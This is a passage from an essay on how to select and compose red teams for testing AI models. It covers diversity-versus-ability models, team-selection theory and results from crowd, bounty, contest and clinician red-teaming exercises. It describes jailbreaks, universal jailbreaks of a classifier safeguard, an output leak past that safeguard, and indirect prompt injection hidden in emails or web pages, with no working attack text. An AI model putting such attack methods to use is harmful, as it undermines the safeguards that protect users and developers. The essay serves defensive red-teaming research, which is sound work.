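Hong and Page offered a theorem to explain the logic of the simulation. There is a finite set of possible solutions, and V gives each one a value between 0 and 1. Exactly one solution, x*, has the value 1. A solver φ starts from any solution x and stops at φ(x). Hong and Page assume the following:

- Solvers never make things worse, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x), and they gain nothing by searching again from where they stopped, so φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
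- No solver reaches x* from every starting point.
- For every solution other than x*, at least one solver moves away from it.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

Solvers are drawn at random, each has some chance of being drawn, and the same one can be drawn more than once. By the theorem, with probability 1, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N₁ smaller than N, such that N₁ randomly drawn solvers do better together than the best N₁ of N others.

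The proof has two steps. First, a large enough random group includes every kind of solver, and together they always reach the best solution, x*, because for any other solution, at least one of them can improve on it. Second, if the pool size N is much larger than the group size N₁, the best N₁ solvers are all copies of the single best one. These copies get stuck in the same places, so together they do no better than one of them, and no single solver always reaches x*.

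In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson illustrated this with a die. Each face stands for one of six solvers, and each roll picks one. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six. Ten thousand rolls will include the best solver far more than 50 times, so the "best 50" are all copies of that solver. The theorem then amounts to the claim that all six solvers together beat one of them. Thompson concluded that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions, and that it has no bearing on hiring because employers cannot choose among copies of the same person.

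She is right that the theorem is nearly trivial, as its short proof suggests. Hong and Page acknowledged that the identical copies result from assuming a finite set of solutions. In a more general version, they wrote, the best solvers are merely similar under reasonable conditions. But even that version describes what happens as the numbers grow very large. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the proof but see no responsible way to use it to make a decision about a real team of limited size.

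Thompson also found a gap in the assumptions. If two solutions have the same value, solvers can move the group back and forth between them without ever improving. Requiring every solution to have a different value closes the gap. More damagingly, she points out that the simulation doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires that some solver can leave the second-highest point on the ring, which is possible only if the highest point is at most 12 steps ahead. On a ring of 2,000 random values, the chance of that is about 0.6%. The theorem therefore can't explain the simulation's results, which have to be judged separately.

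Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, looked at the assumption that there is a single best solver. His counterexample has four solutions. With one choice of values that fits it, the two best solvers behave like this:

| Solution | Value | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | a | c |
| b | 0.3 | b | c |
| c | 0.5 | d | c |
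| d | 1 | d | d |

Solver 1 scores (0.2 + 0.3 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.625, and Solver 2 scores (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.625. Any other solver scores less. Working together, the tied pair always reach d, because Solver 2 gets from a or b to c and Solver 1 gets from c to d. No random group can do better. Hong and Page had written that the best solver is unique if all values differ and all starting points are equally likely, but this example meets both conditions and still has two best solvers.

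An exact tie is unlikely, and the example doesn't show that the theorem is false when its assumptions hold. But if the value of c rises to 0.51, Solver 2 leads by 0.6325 to 0.625 and the theorem applies again. Its "best" group then consists of many copies of Solver 2, which never get past c. An employer hiring the two best people would still choose Solvers 1 and 2, and they would still reach d every time. The able group loses in the theorem because it consists of clones, so we can learn little from its loss about a group of able people.

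Romaniega also proved a theorem with the opposite conclusion. It assumes that some members can make things worse and that members can block each other. Under these assumptions, a group selected for ability beats a more diverse group that is slightly less reliable. He says this theorem has no social content either. It shows how much the outcome depends on the assumptions.

### Randomness or coverage

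Thompson also argued that the random groups won in the simulation because they were random rather than because they were diverse. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve an algorithm. To test her explanation, she built groups with the greatest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

The problem may be that the measure compares two heuristics position by position, so it treats (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different even though they contain the same jumps. When Grim and colleagues instead built groups with as many different jumps as possible, those groups significantly outperformed random ones. They report that Singer, a coauthor, reached a similar conclusion in a separate 2019 reply to Thompson, finding that diverse groups are clearly stronger than random groups by some measures of diversity.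 This seems to answer her objection. The benefit comes from covering the possible jumps, and drawing members at random is one easy way to do that. Someone who knows how the candidates search can do better by choosing deliberately.

Page replied to Thompson in 2015. According to Grim and colleagues, Page and others showed that the problem with ties is easy to fix, and Page had already added a sufficient assumption in a 2007 book. Romaniega objects that Page's statement of the theorem still omits some of the assumptions it needs. Neither the theorem's defenders nor its critics dispute the underlying mechanism. In *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, Landemore and Sakai describe how people who take turns can nudge each other onward, while people who search in the same way may all get stuck at the same point.

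### When skill carries over to new problems

When the values on each ring are random, the solver who does best on one ring has no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues looked at the nine best solvers on each of 100 rings and found that each jump appeared in roughly 20% to 30% of their heuristics. They suggest that "luckiest" would be a better word for these solvers than "best". A real expert, such as someone who can judge the fuel efficiency of cars, should also be able to judge next year's cars well.

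Grim and colleagues smoothed the ring so that solvers could have that kind of skill. They gave random values to only some of the points and connected those values with straight lines, so neighbouring points had similar values. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the random points. Even with slight smoothing, a solver's performance on one ring helped predict its performance on another. Some jumps also became reliably good. A jump of 1 is ideal for climbing a slope, and a jump of 12 has the best chance of clearing a valley.

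With jumps of up to 12 steps, random groups beat groups of the best individuals when the smoothing factor was below 4 and lost to them when it was above 4. The margins were again small. At a factor of 6, the group of the best individuals scored 0.760 and the random group 0.756, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Other changes restored the advantage of random groups. At a smoothing factor of 8, they did better again when members could jump up to 24 steps, because the best individuals then covered a smaller share of the available methods. Larger group sizes also favoured random groups, as did replacing the relay with a tournament, in which all members search from the same point at once and the best result becomes the next starting point. Hong and Page had reported that the choice between relay and tournament did not seem to matter. Grim and colleagues also tested groups that mixed top performers with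 random members, and in many respects these did better than groups of either kind alone.

Reijula and Kuorikoski make the related criticism that random rings have no structure for able solvers to exploit, while having only 12 possible jumps makes variety unusually effective. Ten random solvers have all 12 jumps between them nearly half the time, and can then check every point within reach. The random group wins by a nearly exhaustive search, which would be impossible with thousands of methods to try.

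Reijula and Kuorikoski altered the model by adding a "stairway" of rising values that problem-solvers could climb only by using certain jumps, such as 5 and 12. High-ability groups then generally did better than random groups, especially when groups were small and the stairway required few different jumps. Random groups caught up as groups grew beyond ten members, and did slightly better when the stairway also required many different jumps.

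Reijula and Kuorikoski tried another model that Hong and Page had used in earlier work, in which a solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions and each heuristic flips a fixed set of them. With random starting points and a random order of heuristics, they found no systematic difference between the groups. Part of the reason is that flipping the same decisions twice cancels out. A solver with four heuristics can reach only 2⁴ = 16 solutions, however long the string, and one more heuristic adds little to the group's result. They still think diversity may well beat ability in many real settings, but that showing it will take better models and preferably experiments. Duijf notes in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* that researchers have rarely studied the trade-off between diversity and ability in radically different frameworks.

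For someone choosing a red team, these results make it important to know whether success against one AI model predicts success against the next. If it does, it makes sense to build the team around proven attackers and add a few people who cover what they miss. If developers block old attacks so thoroughly that each new model requires new ideas, last year's ranking is a poorer guide and a wider range of methods is safer. The simulations are much too abstract to use for setting the ratio of proven attackers to other members.

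### Choosing a team by individual scores

An organisation can usually test applicants only individually. In *Team Performance with Test Scores*, Kleinberg and Raghu (2015) asked when an organisation can give each applicant a single score, hire the k highest scorers and still get a nearly optimal team. The answer depends on how the members' results combine.

Average individual performance is the right score for choosing team members if the team's output is the sum of their work, but it can be badly misleading if only the best result counts, as in a contest. Suppose a team has ten places. Steady applicants always produce work worth 1.01, while erratic ones produce work worth 100 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1. Ranking by averages selects ten steady people, whose best result is 1.01. Ten erratic people working independently have a 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, chance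 of at least one success, so their expected best result is about 9.6. In more extreme cases, the best possible team of k people can be nearly k times as good as the team chosen by averages.

Kleinberg and Raghu's remedy is to score each applicant by the best result expected from k independent tries, which they describe as a measure of potential. In the example, steady applicants would score 1.01 and erratic ones 9.6. If applicants' results are independent, a team chosen this way is always within a factor of just under 30 of the best possible team, however large k is. This guarantee is loose, but they also proved that no individual score can guarantee a factor smaller than 9/8.

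No such score exists when a team's value is the number of different things its members find. Kleinberg and Raghu represent each applicant as a set of perspectives and count the distinct perspectives in the team. Counting distinct failure modes is the same problem if each applicant either always or never finds a given mode. Suppose failure modes come in blocks of 11, and each applicant finds ten of the modes in one block. Ten applicants who cover the same block but each miss a different mode find 11 modes between them, while ten who cover different blocks find 100. Every applicant finds ten modes alone, so counting what each one finds can't distinguish the good team from the bad one.

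A more sophisticated score wouldn't solve the problem, because each person's score still wouldn't depend on who else applies. Kleinberg and Raghu proved that for any such score, if there are enough blocks, some pool of applicants includes people from ten different blocks but has its ten highest scorers all in one block. The greedy rule avoids this by judging each candidate against the people already chosen.

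A red team's purpose therefore affects how to select its members. If a developer wants to know whether anyone can get past a particular safeguard, one success is enough, and testers with occasional brilliant results may be worth more than consistent ones. Kleinberg and Raghu's guarantee may not hold exactly, because a strong safeguard could stop all the testers, so their results would not be independent. If the developer wants to find as many failure modes as possible, hiring from the top of a leaderboard could fill the team with people who all know the same technique.

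### Many failures instead of one best answer

In Hong and Page's model, a group searches for one high-scoring solution, and a member's work matters only if it improves the group's solution. A red team looks for many failures and keeps every one it finds, so variety can help even if testers don't build on one another's work. Under the coverage formula, testers who miss different failures make up for one another, and this doesn't depend on Hong and Page's theorem.

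The relay is a closer match for testers who develop one difficult attack together. One person might get a model to discuss a forbidden subject, and another might turn that opening into a full set of instructions. But attackers may disagree about which half-working attack is worth pursuing, whereas everyone on the ring agrees on which of two points is higher. Hong and Page's model also leaves out communication, though they acknowledge that people who represent a problem differently may have trouble understanding each other's solutions.

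In both settings, problem-solvers need to be competent as well as different. Hong and Page's random solvers are all competent. Even the worst one in the run described above scored 84.3, compared with 50 for the average starting point. On a red team, someone with no chance of finding any failure mode adds nothing to coverage, however unusual their approach.

A small chance of finding modes that the rest of the team misses may not justify adding a tester either. In the earlier example of type A and type B testers, a third type A tester adds 0.75 modes to a team of two. A newcomer who searches only the four modes that type A testers never find adds 4p, where p is the chance of finding each one. The newcomer is the better choice only if p is above about 19%. An unusual candidate should therefore have some success in a trial, but can score lower than the strongest attackers.

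### Differences in method and differences in background

The solvers on the ring differ only in their jumps and have no age, gender or nationality. Hong and Page distinguish functional diversity, which is differences in how people represent problems and search for answers, from identity diversity, which includes demographic differences. They find it plausible that race, gender, age or geography can influence how someone thinks about a problem. But they warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict, more trouble communicating and less mutual trust. The model includes none of these problems.

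Grim and colleagues criticise people who cite the simulation as evidence that greater gender diversity will lead to more scientific discoveries. They think it supports that claim no more than their own smoothed rings support the opposite. Learning whether demographic diversity changes what a team finds requires field studies of real teams.

A red team can easily have one kind of diversity without the other. Two testers from different continents may have learned the same jailbreaks from one online forum. Testers with similar backgrounds may also work very differently, with one writing programs that generate thousands of prompts and another holding long conversations in character. An organiser can see such differences in method if candidates log their failed attacks as well as their findings during a trial.

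## Crowds, red-teaming specialists and domain experts

Hong and Page's problem-solvers search in different ways, but all of them are fairly good at it. Potential red-team members vary far more in skill. Some have never tried to make a model fail, some do it professionally, and some know a great deal about medicine or chemistry but little about language models. Most AI red-teaming exercises have used only one of these groups or mixed them without comparing them. Usability research and software security offer more direct measurements of skill, which serve as analogies for AI red teaming.

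### Skill in usability testing and bug hunting

*Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) compared three groups who inspected the same telephone banking service for design problems: 31 novices, 19 usability specialists, and 14 "double specialists" who also knew about telephone services of this kind. The average novice found 22% of the known problems, the average specialist 41%, and the average double specialist 60%. If each novice had an independent 22% chance of finding each problem, four novices together would find about 63% (1 − 0.78⁴), roughly matching one double specialist. It would probably take more novices if some problems were harder to find than others.

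Evaluation skill therefore added about 19 percentage points, and domain knowledge added another 19. But Nielsen had no group who knew telephone services and nothing about usability, so the comparison doesn't show how much domain knowledge helps by itself. It therefore can't tell us how much a physician who has never attacked a model would add to a red team.

Skilled people also disagree. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Studies*, gave four evaluators the same videos of people using a piece of software. Together they listed 93 problems. All four listed 20% of them, and 46% appeared on only one evaluator's list. Hertzum and Jacobsen (2001), in *The Evaluator Effect*, reviewed 11 studies and calculated the agreement between pairs of evaluators as the number of problems both reported divided by the number at least one reported. Average agreement ranged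 from 5% to 65% across studies.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a problem, so the small overlap between two competent people is a weaker case for hiring a second specialist than it first appears. The four evaluators watched identical recordings, so they differed in what they noticed and how they judged it, and an item on only one list may be a false alarm. For a red team, the result applies at least as much to the people who grade transcripts as to those who attack the model.

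Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security flaws, provide evidence on how long a skilled person stays useful on one target. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on the bounty platform HackerOne. A hunter's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme fell quickly with each one found, faster than the rewards for later flaws rose. Hunters tended to move on to newly opened programmes, and older programmes depended on new hunters. These correlations support bringing fresh people to a target, but they don't show that beginners do as well as veterans, because a newcomer to a programme may have years of experience elsewhere.

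### Crowds in 2022 and 2023

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes the best-documented early crowd exercise on a language model, which the researchers ran at Anthropic. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and paid most of them $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of several sizes, without knowing which model they were attacking. They rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful.

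About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, or some 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. Ganguli and colleagues did not publish the share of successful attacks that came from those 50 workers. They did use another model to score how harmful the target model's answers were, and estimated each worker's effectiveness from those scores. Some workers were much better than average and others much worse, but the most active workers were not necessarily the most skilled.

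Of the 324 workers, 115 filled in a demographic survey. Of the respondents, about 52% were women and 47% men, 82% were white, roughly two thirds had a college degree, and nobody reported being under 25. The survey was anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues could not link workers' backgrounds to the kinds of attack they tried.

The crowd missed some kinds of attack. Nobody in it asked for harmful code, even though the models had been trained partly on Python code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found types of successful attack that do not appear in the crowd's data. The staff knew the models well, but they also weren't paid per conversation, so expertise is only one possible reason for the difference. Paying per conversation probably narrowed the range of attacks the crowd tried. Some workers earned more per hour by reusing a template and changing a word or two each time, and Anthropic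 learned very little from those conversations.

Crowdworkers also asked questions whose answers neither they nor the researchers could reliably assess, such as requests for help making explosives or illegal drugs. Graders often disagreed even on ordinary conversations. Three reviewers and the original attacker rated the success of a sample of 1,000 attacks on a five-point scale. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised kappa to 0.49.

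The public exercise at DEF CON in August 2023 had more participants but fewer attempts. According to the organisers' 2024 transparency report, 2,244 visitors held 17,469 conversations with eight models, and about 15% of these ended in an accepted success. The organisers set 21 tasks in advance. The task list in *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* includes getting a model to produce economic misinformation and to make a false statement based on a demographic stereotype. With tasks like these, a crowd can show how easily ordinary people produce a known kind of failure, but it has less opportunity to report one the organisers had not thought of.

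### Bounty hunters against a single safeguard

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the much narrower question of whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak for a safeguard Anthropic had built. The safeguard reads a model's inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a single approach that gets past the safeguard on nearly every request in that field.

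Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, including experienced red teamers, and offered up to $15,000. It counted 183 active participants. Each had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and pay depended on how many they got. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six with detail similar to the unprotected model's.

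One report at first appeared to succeed completely, but a mistake in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the safeguard flagged an answer. The participant had found a real failure mode, though in a part of the system that the exercise was not designed to test. A developer who records only whether each attempt counted as a universal jailbreak could easily lose a finding like this.

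A small invited group can miss what a larger one finds. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a later version of the system to the public for about a week, and 339 people took part. Four got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This doesn't prove that open crowds are better than invited specialists, because the systems differed. The safeguards that made the bounty prototype hard to break also made it refuse many harmless requests, and Anthropic had reduced those refusals in later versions.

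### Open competitions since 2024

The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attack anonymised models for prizes. The first, in September and October 2024, drew 631 participants who made about 100,000 attempts on 25 models, according to Gray Swan (2024). By December 2026 the company had held 19 contests with 8.5 million conversations and 147 models, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

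Two of these contests have detailed published results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Participants tried to make AI agents break their operators' rules. The agents were models that could use tools such as a shop's ordering system or a patient database. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it also left no sign of itself in the agent's reply.

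| Exercise | People | Attempts | Successes | How organisers sorted targets or results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic crowdworkers | 324 | 38,961 | about 35%, by self-rating | 20 topics, for a sample |
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | about 15% | 21 set tasks |
| Agent contest, 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | over 62,000 (3.4%) | 44 scenarios in four categories |
| Prompt-injection contest | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 (3.2%) | 27 attack strategies |

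The success rates are not comparable because the models, tasks and definitions of success differ. The last column counts what attackers were after (topics and scenarios) or how they went about it (strategies), not failure modes.

Dziemian and colleagues report that the 50 most active of their 464 participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. These 50 averaged nearly 4,800 attempts and about 150 successes each, while everyone else averaged about 80 attempts and two or three successes.

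These totals don't show that a red team needs only the top 50. If the top 50's share of the successes matches their share of the attempts, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else, roughly 3% of the time. (The 50 people with the most successes may differ slightly from the 50 who made the most attempts. In that case, the 50 who made the most attempts did no better than average, and possibly worse.) Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence, but persistence would explain the totals just as well. The top 50 may also have taken on harder targets, and people who succeed early have more reason to continue. To separate skill from persistence, an organiser would need each person's results on the same targets with the same number of attempts.

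Many participants never succeed. One summary in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 red teamers, of whom 1,179 had at least one success, though the contests it covers are not named. An open contest is therefore partly a way to screen a large number of people for red-teaming ability.

Some successful red-teamers have unexpected backgrounds. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the top performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a screening process based only on job titles would have rejected. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. He still thinks a student from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience.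 His company recruits such people, so he has an interest in saying so, but the lawyer's record makes the claim plausible.

### How many kinds of attack the crowd found

Dziemian and colleagues tried to sort the attempts by strategy. A language model wrote more than 150,000 short descriptions of the strategies used in the submissions. Software grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, which another model and the researchers then reduced to 27 strategies. The number of kinds of attack depends on how finely they are grouped, but both counts are far lower than the 8,648 successful attempts. A typical attempt combined about four strategies.

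The number of successes against each model rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts. A count of distinct failure modes would probably flatten as participants ran out of easy ones to find. The steady rise in successes is consistent with participants reusing attacks that worked, and Dziemian and colleagues link some sudden rises to the discovery of widely applicable attacks.

They also searched the successful attacks for near-identical texts that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five groups. The largest contained 63 attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five groups were each written entirely by one person. This seems to give some support for large crowds, since without those four people the contest would have missed four very general attacks. But grouping attacks by similar wording exaggerates how much depended on each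 person, because one person's attacks naturally resemble each other, and somebody else may have exploited the same weakness in different words.

Which models a tester beats might be a better measure of their value. Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models in the contest. The 44 that had beaten the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Someone with a few successes against the most resistant model may have more to offer than someone with hundreds against weak ones. But 44 attacks is a small sample, and it may include several versions of the same idea.

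Repeated attacks can also hurt a developer who trains a model on them. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which agents became easier to hijack after training on more prompt-injection attacks. Zorz warns that a larger set of attacks may be one attack repeated many times.

### What the prizes reward

The rules of the 2025 agent contest, in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, divided $171,800 as follows:

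| Prize | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leaderboards for the most successes | $86,000 |
| Pools shared out equally per success | $45,000 |
| First to make a given model fail on every task in a wave | $25,800 |
| Most cases of a model refusing a harmless request | $10,000 |
| Newcomers' first success | $5,000 |

Just over three quarters of the money, $131,000, therefore depended on the number of successes. The leaderboards counted only one success per person for each combination of model and task, so nobody could climb by repeatedly breaking the same model on the same task. But a participant could use one method on every combination and receive credit each time.

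Suppose a wave has ten models and nine tasks. Ana finds one method that works on all 90 model-task combinations. Ben finds five unrelated methods that each work on two, for 10 successes in total. At $5 per success, the value in the organisers' illustration, Ana earns $450 from the shared pool and Ben earns $50, which is below the $100 minimum for a payout. Ana's prize is reasonable, because the weakness she found may well be the most urgent to repair, but the rules give her little reason to look for a second method.

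Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* page promises customers that participants are "incentivized to find what's novel". New tasks each week and bonuses for being first do encourage some novelty. But in the 2025 rules, only the $10,000 offered for needless refusals required a participant's entries to differ meaningfully from one another, even across models and tasks.

That requirement would be a good model for the main prizes. Judges could count the different methods each participant found, including those that others also found. Paying only for the first report of each method would leave the developer without the duplicates needed to estimate coverage. The judging would be expensive, and participants would argue over what counts as different. But contest organisers already handle appeals about whether an attack succeeded, and they could pay for this kind of judging on a sample of entries.

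### What clinicians contribute

Medicine has produced the clearest published examples of red teaming with domain experts outside the work on dangerous capabilities, where biologists and security professionals are prominent. In *Red Teaming ChatGPT in Medicine to Yield Real-World Insights on Model Behavior* (Chang et al., 2025), 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals worked in teams to test several versions of ChatGPT on realistic clinical cases. Six medically trained reviewers then re-examined the 1,504 answers to 376 prompts and judged 20.1% inappropriate for reasons of safety, privacy, accuracy or bias.

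Of the answers that were appropriate from GPT-3.5, the oldest model, 21.5% became inappropriate in later models. These regressions would be hard to notice without people able to judge each answer. But the teams mixed engineers and clinicians, so the study can't show what either group would have missed without the other.

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh et al., 2025) describes a 2024 conference workshop where people with clinical and computational backgrounds looked for realistic prompts that would lead a model to give harmful answers. Balazadeh and colleagues argue that clinicians can identify vulnerabilities that developers without clinical training may not recognise. This claim is plausible and motivated the workshop, but the workshop did not test it, because no team of developers attempted the same task without clinicians.

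Draelos and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Provide Unsafe Answers to Patient-Posed Medical Questions*, had physicians assess 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 questions of the kind patients ask. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for the best chatbot to 43.2% for the worst, and the share of unsafe ones from about 5% to 13%. The questions required no skill in attacking models. The physicians contributed the ability to recognize when a fluent, confident answer could injure someone. The study did not have lay people grade the same answers, so it does not show how much the physicians' expertise added, but the patients who ask such questions are not well equipped to spot the errors themselves.

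Red teaming in a medical setting doesn't always require medical knowledge. *Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2025) describes an exercise that the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston held in November 2024 to test whether its internal AI tool would reproduce protected text. Forty-two people from universities, companies and government worked in four teams, each assigned a different kind of text. The book team extracted exact dedications and nearly exact passages. The news team failed to extract articles, the scientific paper team got only summaries, and the clinical notes team found that the privacy safeguards worked. Because the teams worked on different kinds of text, it's unclear whether the book team was better or had an easier task. Judging the results mostly meant comparing them with the originals, which people without medical training might do equally well.

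### Matching people to the work

In these exercises, a finding requires someone to get the model to fail and someone to recognise the failure. If these two events are independent, the chance of a finding is the product of their probabilities, which helps to explain when a domain expert is worth the cost.

Suppose a red-teaming specialist has a 60% chance of getting a model to make a subtle medical error but only a 20% chance of noticing it, while a physician has a 20% chance of eliciting the error and a 90% chance of noticing it. These numbers are invented for illustration. Alone, the specialist finds the error 12% of the time and the physician 18%. If they work separately and pool their reports, they find it about 28% of the time (1 − 0.88 × 0.82). If the physician also reads the specialist's transcripts, they find it about 61% of the time, because at least one of them elicits the error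 68% of the time and the physician notices it in 90% of those cases.

The specialist finds an obvious failure, such as a racial slur, 60% of the time, and the physician finds it 20% of the time. Adding the physician raises the chance that at least one of them finds it only from 60% to 68%. A developer worried mainly about failures that anyone can recognise should therefore spend the money on people who are good at getting the model to produce them.

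Red-teaming specialists are most clearly useful against strong safeguards, where one success may take many hours and most people give up. The evidence for this is only correlational. A trial against a resistant model, with equal time and attempts for everyone, would identify these specialists better than leaderboard rankings do.

The average member of a large crowd may never succeed in an attack, which makes large crowds harder to justify by individual performance. Crowds can supply repeated attempts on known problems, though automated attackers can increasingly do this too, and they can show how easily an ordinary user runs into a failure. They also bring in people no recruiter would have looked for. An organiser could use an open contest to find these people, then invite those with the most distinct methods to join a smaller team with more time and better access.

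Domain experts are usually the most expensive members and have the least time. Nielsen's work on double specialists suggests that the ideal member has both kinds of skill, and an organiser might partly achieve this by giving clinicians a day's practice at attacking models. A physician with only a few hours available should probably choose realistic cases at the start, read the most doubtful transcripts at the end, and leave the attacking to others.

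## Differences of background, language and lived experience

A physician can spot a dangerous medical answer because of years of training. People also notice problems because of the languages they speak, where they grew up or how others have treated them. An organiser who wants a red team to have this second kind of knowledge may recruit for demographic diversity, meaning differences in attributes such as gender, age, ethnicity and nationality. Hundreds of studies have measured how demographic diversity relates to the performance of ordinary working teams. Far fewer have examined AI red teams, and most of those had no comparison group of testers from another background.

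### What studies of working teams found

*The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 correlations from 615 reports. A correlation of 0 means that more diverse teams tend to perform no better or worse than less diverse ones, and a correlation of 1 would mean that performance and diversity rise together in a perfect straight line.

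| Type of diversity | Most common measures | Correlation (95% interval) | Chance that the more diverse of two teams does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age | 0.014 (0.001 to 0.026) | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | Level of education, type of degree | 0.020 (0.001 to 0.039) | 50.6% |
| Job-related | Length of service, function | 0.042 (0.025 to 0.058) | 51.3% |

The chance in the last column is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. This formula assumes that diversity and performance both follow bell curves. All three correlations are positive but far below 0.1, the smallest value that Wallrich and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as substantial. Even a correlation of 0.1 would explain only 1% of the variation in performance.

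Wallrich and colleagues also summarise earlier meta-analyses, which found equally weak links. Across 92 studies, Bell and colleagues (2011) found that teams with more gender and ethnic diversity did slightly worse, and teams whose members came from different job functions did slightly better. Across 146 studies, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) found no significant link for demographic diversity (−0.02) and a small positive one for job-related diversity (0.05).

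The correlations vary widely around these averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimated that 80% of the underlying correlations lie between about −0.17 and 0.22, so diversity goes with noticeably better performance in some settings and noticeably worse in others. They had limited success in explaining this variation. Cognitive and job-related diversity were more positively linked to performance when the task was complex, which they judged by the education or expertise it required. Across all types of diversity, the correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.020 for other teams. It was also higher when the outcome was creativity or innovation. But the link for demographic diversity was no stronger for complex or creative tasks.

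Wallrich and colleagues also expected diversity to help more when a team needs many different ideas, as a red team usually does, than when it has to agree on one. They found no significant difference, but only 90 of their 646 samples had enough information about the team's goal for this comparison.

Most of the data are correlations observed at one time, so they can't show that diversity caused the performance. A successful organisation may attract a wider range of applicants, which would produce a positive correlation even if diversity had no effect. Experiments were rare and mostly done in artificial laboratory settings, though their results did not differ significantly from the rest. Significant negative results for demographic diversity also seemed less likely to be published than positive ones, so even 0.014 may be too high. Wallrich and colleagues still think the small averages are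 informative, because a strong and general causal effect would probably have produced larger ones.

### Why team performance is a poor stand-in for failures found

The performance measures in these studies included company profits, managers' ratings and sports results. Nearly half of the studies were about management teams. A management team has to settle on a decision and carry it out, while a red team can keep every failure that any member finds.

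Team performance also reflects both the benefits and the drawbacks of diversity. People with different knowledge bring more ideas, but they may also trust each other less or split into factions. A meta-analysis by Traylor, Dinh and colleagues, which drew on 38,304 teams, linked demographic diversity to more social categorisation, or sorting teammates into "us" and "them". Testers who work alone and pool their findings afterwards largely avoid this problem. Diversity could therefore benefit them even if its correlation with performance is near zero in teams that interact.

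Performance ratings can also fail to show how much people's findings overlap. Kleinberg and Raghu found the same weakness in choosing a team by individual scores.

None of this shows that demographic diversity reduces overlap. Age, gender and years of service are at best rough proxies for functional diversity, meaning the differences in method that Hong and Page modelled. The meta-analyses give good reason to doubt that demographic diversity improves teamwork in general, but they don't show whether it helps a red team find more problems.

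### Recognising an output as harmful

A tester's background could affect which attacks they try and which outputs they recognise as harmful. If it affects only recognition, an organiser can keep the same attackers and change who reads the transcripts.

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, to look for cultural bias in four language models. One tester asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and asked the model to choose suitable names. It called the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the tester flagged the dialogue after recognizing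 that the Chinese, Indian and Malay names matched local stereotypes about each group's vices. A foreign reader might have seen only a harmless story about three men who regret their crimes.

In Weidinger and colleagues' study, graders from the targeted group found more breaches of the hate-speech rule than outsiders did. The two sets of graders also seemed to object to different things. Insiders more often flagged indirect references to their group and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and more often cited a refusal or disclaimer as a reason to pass an answer.

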